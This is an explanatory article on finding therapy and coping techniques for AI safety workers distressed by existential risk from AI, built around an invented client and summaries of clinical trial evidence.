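Human Line, another peer support group that comes up in searches about AI and distress, is for people harmed by delusions that involved a chatbot, not for people whose problem is fear of extinction. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the group meets on Discord and that its moderators don't consider it a replacement for therapy.

### Why people can't find help while coaches have free time

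In August 2026, an AI safety worker wrote on the effective altruism forum that the existing directories hadn't helped much in the search for a therapist. A coach replied that there was plenty of capacity. In nearly five years, the coach had received perhaps a dozen inquiries from the community, not counting those at conferences, and had taken on fewer than half. The coach also pointed to the 80 providers in the Navigator and to a 122-member chat channel for coaches and therapists.

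Both could easily be right. The coach's free hours don't help someone who needs a therapist, and most listed therapists won't suit a given client. Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wanted a specialist licensed in California in April 2023. Of the eight therapists Scammell and DivineMango listed, five worked in Europe. One of the three Americans was in New York, and another, licensed in three north-eastern states, was fully booked. The entry for the third didn't name a state. That left one possible therapist, and the researcher would still have had to ask about insurance and available appointments.

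Some people never look for help. Rethink Wellbeing says it often meets effective altruists who are averse to looking after themselves, and it has trouble reaching people who don't read the forums. But lack of interest can't be the whole explanation, because more than 350 people applied for 55 places in the programme's first year, according to Rethink Wellbeing's *Applications Open*. The course was cheap and well publicised, with a clear application form, and it attracted far more people than this coach did.

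The Mental Health Navigator once ran a service in which volunteers met people one to one and, in the pilot, looked for care that suited their needs, location and insurance. It closed the service in early 2024, after most of the volunteers moved on and it couldn't afford the £400–500 needed to recruit and train each new one. It has no plans to bring the service back, partly because chatbots and better filters now make it easier to search alone. That is reasonable for finding names, but someone who phones therapists every month would know which of them have free appointments, so an exhausted client would have fewer calls to make.

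### What employers and funders could do

The August post suggested a network of vetted therapists who have experience with AI safety clients, which is close to what Ramaiz is trying to build. It also suggested that employers pay for therapy and train managers to support their staff, and that the community stop admiring people for overwork. Its other proposals were peer support circles and an AI safety version of Rethink Wellbeing's groups. Rethink Wellbeing has offered its course to organisations as a free benefit for staff. The post named Coefficient Giving (a large philanthropic funder) and the EA Infrastructure Fund as possible sources of money for new projects.

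To show that this would be worth paying for, the writer asked Claude Fable 5, an AI model, how much work the field loses to mental health problems. Its estimate was 6–7% of total output, with an 80% chance of the true figure being between about 3% and 13%. The writer only skimmed its reasoning, but guessed that the real loss was larger and that the field should pay at least millions of dollars to reduce it by one percentage point.

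This number is too uncertain for funders to rely on. Nobody has measured the output of AI safety workers, let alone compared distressed workers with calm ones, so the model's estimate and its range are both guesses. Another commenter raised the more basic problem that believing the stakes are enormous makes people anxious but also makes them change careers and work hard. An estimate of how much anxiety reduces the field's output would have to separate the two effects.

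Many employers already pay for therapy without proving that it raises output, so the case for therapy benefits doesn't depend on an estimate of that effect. Privacy may matter more than money, because staff are more likely to use a benefit if they can book a session without telling their manager. Freelance researchers and fellows between grants have no employer to pay for therapy, so funders could include money for mental health care in their grants.

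### Questions for a first call

Many therapists offer a short call before the first full session. These questions are worth asking:

- **Can you treat me where I live, and what happens if I move?** A client who expects to travel should name the places.
- **What do you charge, and when is your next regular appointment?** Someone with insurance should also ask whether the therapist accepts it.
- **How would you treat my main problem, and how long do people usually stay?** The problem here is the insomnia, panic or low mood, and the therapist should be able to describe a plan.
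- **I think AI could kill everyone. How would you work with that?** A good therapist might ask what the thought does to the client's days. One who promises that everything will be fine, or who agrees that everyone is doomed, is less promising.
- **What do you write down, and who can see it?** This includes insurers and any software that records or summarises sessions. The therapist should also explain when the law would require them to break confidentiality, such as when someone's life is in danger.
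- **What do you do if you know a client's colleagues or friends?** In a small field, the therapist may also be treating the client's manager or former partner, and may go to the same parties.

A client who works as a researcher may have signed an agreement not to discuss unpublished work, and describing that work to a therapist could break it. The therapist usually doesn't need the details. The client can start by saying, "I saw a test result at work that frightened me, and I can't tell my friends." Coaches and members of a support group generally don't have a therapist's legal duty of confidentiality, so clients should tell them even less about unpublished work.

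A therapist can't fully answer the last question on the list, because confidentiality prevents them from saying who their other clients are. They can explain how they would handle a conflict, such as by referring one of the clients elsewhere, and whether they would say hello at a conference. A client who doesn't like the answers can call another therapist.

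## What practitioners advise and how the techniques work

Several techniques from ordinary therapy leave a person's p(doom) alone and change what they do when they are afraid.

Greenberg explains most of the techniques in the 80,000 Hours episode and gives most of the advice, since Rodriguez's unnamed therapists mainly describe the problems. Rodriguez says in the episode that neither she nor Greenberg is an expert on the overlap between mental health and existential risk. Greenberg knows the techniques from writing a book, *The 12 Levers*, with the clinical psychologist Jeremy Stevenson. They went through more than 100 self-help books and more than 20 therapies for the book, which came out on the same day as the episode.

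Hannah Boettcher, a therapist, says in 80,000 Hours' *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges* that many of her clients think there is an appreciable chance of an existential catastrophe in their lifetimes, though this is seldom their main reason for coming to therapy.

Another invented case shows how the techniques fit together. Jonas is 31, researches AI safety and has a p(doom) of 20%. He checks AI news about 40 times a day for two minutes each time, or about 80 minutes in total. He sleeps badly, has stopped seeing most of his friends, and has just started weekly therapy.

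### The magic dial

Jonas tells his therapist that he doesn't want to be calm, because a one-in-five chance of everyone dying deserves fear. David Burns, who helped popularise CBT, found that patients often resist treatment for this kind of reason. They think the therapist wants to reduce a feeling to zero, which seems wrong to them. So Burns asks them to imagine a magic dial that controls the feeling and to say where they would set it.

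Asking people where they would set their fear on a dial separates how bad the danger is from how much fear is useful. Rodriguez felt that constant fear was proportionate to the facts, but when Greenberg asked her about the dial, she saw at once that she would turn hers far down, though not to zero. Jonas rates his fear at 80 out of 100, and his therapist asks how it has helped him lately. Fear led him into the field three years ago, but last month he lost nine nights' sleep to it and did no extra research, so he chooses a setting of 25.

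Choosing 25 on the dial doesn't bring the fear down to 25, and Jonas could make things worse by treating the number as a target and panicking whenever he is above it. Greenberg points out that feelings come in waves, so people in deep grief can eat breakfast without thinking of the person who died and be in tears by the afternoon. The dial mostly gives Jonas a reason to try the other techniques. Someone who would leave it at 100 because they think only fear makes them work could first try a small task with a different motive, such as curiosity or working with a friend.

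### Why checking the news keeps the fear alive

Jonas looked at frightening news 40 times a day, and it did not cure his fear. Reading such news can feel brave, and it resembles exposure, a treatment in which people repeatedly face what frightens them until they learn that they can bear it.

Greenberg has a friend who is extremely afraid of flying but flies regularly. The friend constantly checks the weather reports, and if the forecast is doubtful he cancels or travels another way. He learns only that flying is safe when the weather is perfect and he has checked it, so he stays afraid. Boettcher describes the same mistake in someone with a spider phobia who walks through the spider exhibit at the zoo squinting and ready to run.

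Checking the weather and checking the news are both safety behaviours. Each time Jonas looks at X and finds no disaster, he feels better for a few minutes. He attributes the relief to looking, and soon needs to look again.

Rodriguez raises the objection that flying is safe and AI may not be. Jonas therefore can't learn that AI is safe, but he can learn that his checking doesn't make anyone safer and that he can get through an afternoon without knowing what has happened. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of checks reveal no new danger and only remind people of an old one. If so, Jonas's 40 checks a day reveal at most about one new danger, and that news can almost always wait until lunch.

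### A fixed system for following AI news

Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one general news story a day. AI safety workers can't ignore AI news completely, so he suggests they choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. He compares this to keeping a to-do list, which lets people stop trying to remember everything once they trust that it's all on the list.

Jonas and his therapist agree on these rules:

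1. He picks three sources that would, between them, report anything important.
2. He reads them at 12:30 for 20 minutes, and never in bed.
3. A colleague promises to phone if something needs his attention the same day.
4. When he wants to check at another time, he notices the urge and carries on with what he was doing.

For worries that come up outside the news slot, Boettcher recommends scheduling "worry time" in the calendar. During it, people work on the problem or plan what to do. If there is nothing they can do, they can be kind to themselves or talk to someone. If they start worrying at another time, such as during a concert, they remind themselves that they have set aside time for it tomorrow and return to the music.

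Jonas's next six weeks might go like this:

| Week | What happens | News checks a day | Average fear (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No rules | 40 | 80 |
| 1 | He counts his checks and turns off notifications | 31 | 78 |
| 2 | He starts the 12:30 rule | 14 | 84 |
| 3 | An impressive new model comes out on Tuesday | 23 | 82 |
| 4 | He returns to the rule and adds worry time | 8 | 66 |
| 6 | He keeps both | 3 | 48 |

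His fear rises in week 2 because he has given up something that relieved it. Many people would decide at this point that the rule isn't working. In week 3 he reads about the new model until two in the morning, and his therapist treats this as practice for the next release.

Jonas would also break the rules if he asked colleagues every hour whether they had seen anything interesting, because that is still checking. He may have been scrolling because he was tired, in which case filling the time with extra work won't help. Greenberg advises finding another activity that meets the same need and that people are glad afterwards to have done, such as a walk or a call to a friend.

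### Behavioural activation

Jonas has also been turning down invitations because he expects to be miserable company. Behavioural activation, a treatment for depression, addresses this kind of withdrawal. People who feel low stop doing things they enjoy or value, which leaves them with even less to feel good about. In treatment, they resume activities such as going out to dinner before they feel motivated, and without having to settle whether life has meaning.

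The person lists activities they usually enjoy, including ones they no longer expect to enjoy. They predict how enjoyable each one will be, do it, and rate it again afterwards. According to Greenberg, people usually enjoy the activities more than they predicted. Here are Jonas's ratings for weeks 3 and 4, out of 10:

| Activity | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing with an old friend | 3 | 6 |
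| Cooking dinner for his sister | 2 | 5 |
| A walk without his phone | 4 | 6 |
| Watching a film alone | 5 | 4 |
| A board-game night with other AI researchers | 6 | 3 |

His average prediction was 4.0 and his average rating was 4.8, a small difference. The individual ratings are more useful. He was most wrong about the two evenings he nearly cancelled, and the board-game night disappointed him because everyone talked about when AGI would arrive. Greenberg's survey respondents often advised newcomers to have friends outside the field, and he recalls social events in the San Francisco Bay Area where he couldn't have a single conversation about anything but AI.

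Choosing activities for self-improvement can easily spoil the exercise. If Jonas lists "read a textbook" because it seems like a good use of his time, he will probably feel guilty when he doesn't do it. An ambitious first step, such as a week's hiking, can also fail, because someone who is very low may not manage to pack.

### Acceptance

Acceptance means no longer fighting a possibility mentally while still acting to prevent it. Greenberg gives the example of a patient who will probably die within a year but has some chance of surviving. A patient in denial may skip treatment, and the frightening thought keeps returning because they have to keep pushing it away. A patient who fully accepts that they may die can stop struggling with the thought and still go to every appointment.

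Greenberg thinks people keep struggling as long as they measure their situation against an expectation that no longer fits. Someone left with $7,000 after losing $3,000 to a scam hates seeing that balance, while someone who had $4,000 and received a $3,000 windfall is delighted by it. Jonas grew up assuming that he and everyone he knew would probably live to old age, and each piece of bad news hurts partly because he still compares it with that future.

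Boettcher describes how to accept a feeling. Jonas could begin by naming the thought: "I'm having the thought that we won't make it." Therapists call this defusion. It differs from weighing the evidence because he doesn't ask whether the thought is true. Next he finds where he feels the dread, perhaps as a tightness in his chest, and lets it stay there. Then he chooses what to do, with the dread still present.

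People often mistake acceptance for giving up. Jonas also shouldn't assume that the patient's prognosis applies to him, since he thinks humanity will probably survive. A subtler mistake is to use acceptance to get rid of the feeling. If Jonas keeps checking whether the tightness has gone, he is fighting it again. Researchers may also be tempted to study acceptance instead of practising it. Boettcher warns that understanding a mental health problem intellectually feels like most of the work but is "approximately none" of it.

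### Talking to family about feelings before facts

Jonas's last conversation with his sister about AI ended in an argument about whether chatbots can think. Greenberg advises against trying to convince relatives of the risk unless they are curious, because an argument makes both sides feel further apart. Most people can sympathise with someone who is having a hard time, even if they think the cause is far-fetched.

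Over dinner Jonas says, "I have to think about frightening things at work, and I haven't been sleeping." His sister says that surely someone has it under control. He could spend the next hour correcting her, but instead he says, "Maybe. I'd just like some company this month." She suggests dinner every Thursday.

It won't always go so well. Rodriguez suspected that some of her own friends and relatives would find her strange however she put it. Greenberg conceded that they might, but thought they could very likely relate to some part of the experience. The approach would also fail if Jonas used his insomnia to restart the argument.

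The facts are harder to avoid with colleagues. When a friend takes a job that Jonas considers dangerous, Greenberg advises asking about the friend's motives before assuming the friend is reckless or greedy. The friend may want to prevent the same catastrophe and disagree only about how to do it.

### Advice from people who expect a catastrophe

Some people who think catastrophe is much more likely than Jonas does have written about how they live with that belief. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a 2025 LessWrong post, a new parent puts the chance that superintelligence goes well at perhaps 3% or 5%, and isn't sure that their daughter will reach adolescence. The writer compares the feeling to having a terminally ill loved one, except that everyone else is ill too.

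This guide draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, as Boettcher does, and tells readers to accept their feelings without accepting the situation. It encourages them to enjoy good food and time with their children even while they feel dread. The writer also notices a temptation to raise one's p(doom), because certainty can be easier to bear than uncertainty, and suspects that depression makes all predictions gloomier. Both are good reasons to distrust an estimate that rose sharply during a bad month.

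Boettcher advises people to put the subject aside for most of the day, but the guide's writer rejects deliberate distraction and would rather look at the danger too much than too little, even if that does the writer some harm. This approach may suit someone who tends to avoid the subject, but it would be bad advice for Jonas, who already looks 40 times a day. For people who can't think about anything else, the guide recommends exposure and response prevention, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder in which the person faces a trigger and then refrains from the usual ritual. Jonas, for example, might read one alarming article and not look for reactions to it.

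In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky describes three methods he uses. First, as a fiction writer, he thinks a character who goes mad because the world is ending is a cliché, so he declines to be that character. Second, he refuses to make the end of the world a story about himself. Third, he decides to stay sane, and doesn't tell himself that any particular breakdown is the natural response to bad news.

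Yudkowsky expects almost nobody to be able to copy him, but his second and third methods share an idea with the magic dial, which is that the size of the danger doesn't oblige anyone to break down. Raymond Arnold, who asked him to write the post, had found that similar advice helped him become less melodramatic. The main difference from clinical advice is that therapists teach skills through practice and don't expect a decision to be enough. Yudkowsky calls going crazy over the end of the world "a skill issue", meaning that it may be solvable, but someone having panic attacks could easily take that as blame. He accepts that some problems come from brain chemistry and that medication may be the easier solution.

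Ozy Brennan interviewed people who expect superintelligence soon and are calm about it for Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* quotes Matthew Gray, who has multiple sclerosis and regards AI as a third terminal condition, after ageing and MS. Brennan objected that losing 42 of an expected 47 years would be upsetting. The interviewees replied that nobody was ever guaranteed those years, so people have been coping with the same problem all their lives.

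This answer works better for one's own death than for everyone's. A reader who was comforted by the thought of leaving work behind replied that an apocalypse would erase that too. Greenberg says people can face an enormous loss with courage, as soldiers have when their whole community was in danger, and that terror would only make them fight worse. He doesn't claim extinction is no worse than an individual death.

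*the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism*, a hostile blog post, quotes more of the interviews. One person recommends enjoying hot showers and escape rooms, and another would rather die having fun on a trampoline than crying to the "Moonlight Sonata". This is close to behavioural activation. The blogger concludes that these people are faking their fear, because frightened people do uncomfortable things. But Brennan sought out calm people, and the techniques are meant to produce calm, so their calm doesn't show that they are faking. The blogger's criticism about money is stronger, because advice to drink the good wine is easier to follow on a secure salary.

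### Does it help to take action?

Greenberg thinks hope depends on feeling able to do something worthwhile. This fits the survey, in which some respondents' anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, though burnout and guilt were also common complaints.

Both effects are plausible. Someone who only reads about the danger feels helpless, and a first task gives them something to do and people to do it with. After a few years, though, they may feel personally responsible for the outcome. Boettcher suggests turning dread into actions the person can take, and treating the dread as unhelpful once it leads only to rumination or keeps the body constantly tense.

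A frightened accountant might therefore volunteer for two hours a week and see how it feels before quitting a job. The task should have an end, such as writing one letter or helping at one event. Jonas already works on AI safety all day, so more action is unlikely to help him, and he would probably gain more from stopping work at six. Rodriguez finds it useful to think about the possible futures in which effort makes a difference. She does her part for those and lets herself feel sad about the ones where nothing would have worked.

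### What trials have found

No published trial appears to have tested a treatment for AI doom anxiety. In Greenberg's survey, the things people most often found helpful after trying them were therapy, medication and talking to friends and family, but people who improve tend to credit whatever they were doing at the time. The best evidence comes from trials with other patients. Researchers often report results as an effect size, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. About 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

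Behavioural activation has the strongest support. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 25 randomised comparisons with control groups and found an effect size of 0.74 on depression, although many of the trials were small or of low quality. COBRA, a larger English trial published in 2016, randomly assigned 440 adults with depression to behavioural activation or CBT. A year later both groups averaged 8.4 on a depression scale of 0 to 27, even though junior mental health workers delivered the behavioural activation and experienced therapists delivered the CBT. These results probably apply well to an AI safety worker who is depressed, because the treatment doesn't depend on what the person believes about the future. They provide weaker support for treating someone who is anxious but not depressed.

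The closest comparison for acceptance is therapy for people with advanced cancer. The CALM trial, published in 2018, randomly assigned 305 patients to usual care, either alone or with a short course of therapy that covered relationships, meaning and mortality. The therapy reduced depression slightly, with effect sizes of 0.23 after three months and 0.29 after six. Like Jonas, those patients faced a real danger that no therapist could argue away. But they had a diagnosis, and many could take comfort in expecting their families to outlive them, which someone who fears extinction can't do.

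Climate distress is a closer match, because it too concerns a threat to everyone. In a Swedish pilot trial from 2023, 60 people distressed about climate change either took an eight-week online CBT course or joined a waiting list. The course had medium to large effects on depression and stress. However, the trial was small, and treatments tend to look more effective when compared with a waiting list. Across meta-analyses of therapy for depression, the average effect size is about 0.66 against a waiting list and 0.52 against usual care. Alarming developments are also more frequent in AI, where they come every few days, so a climate course adapted for AI anxiety might need to spend more time on how often people check the news. Nobody has yet tested whether rules like Jonas's help people manage this.
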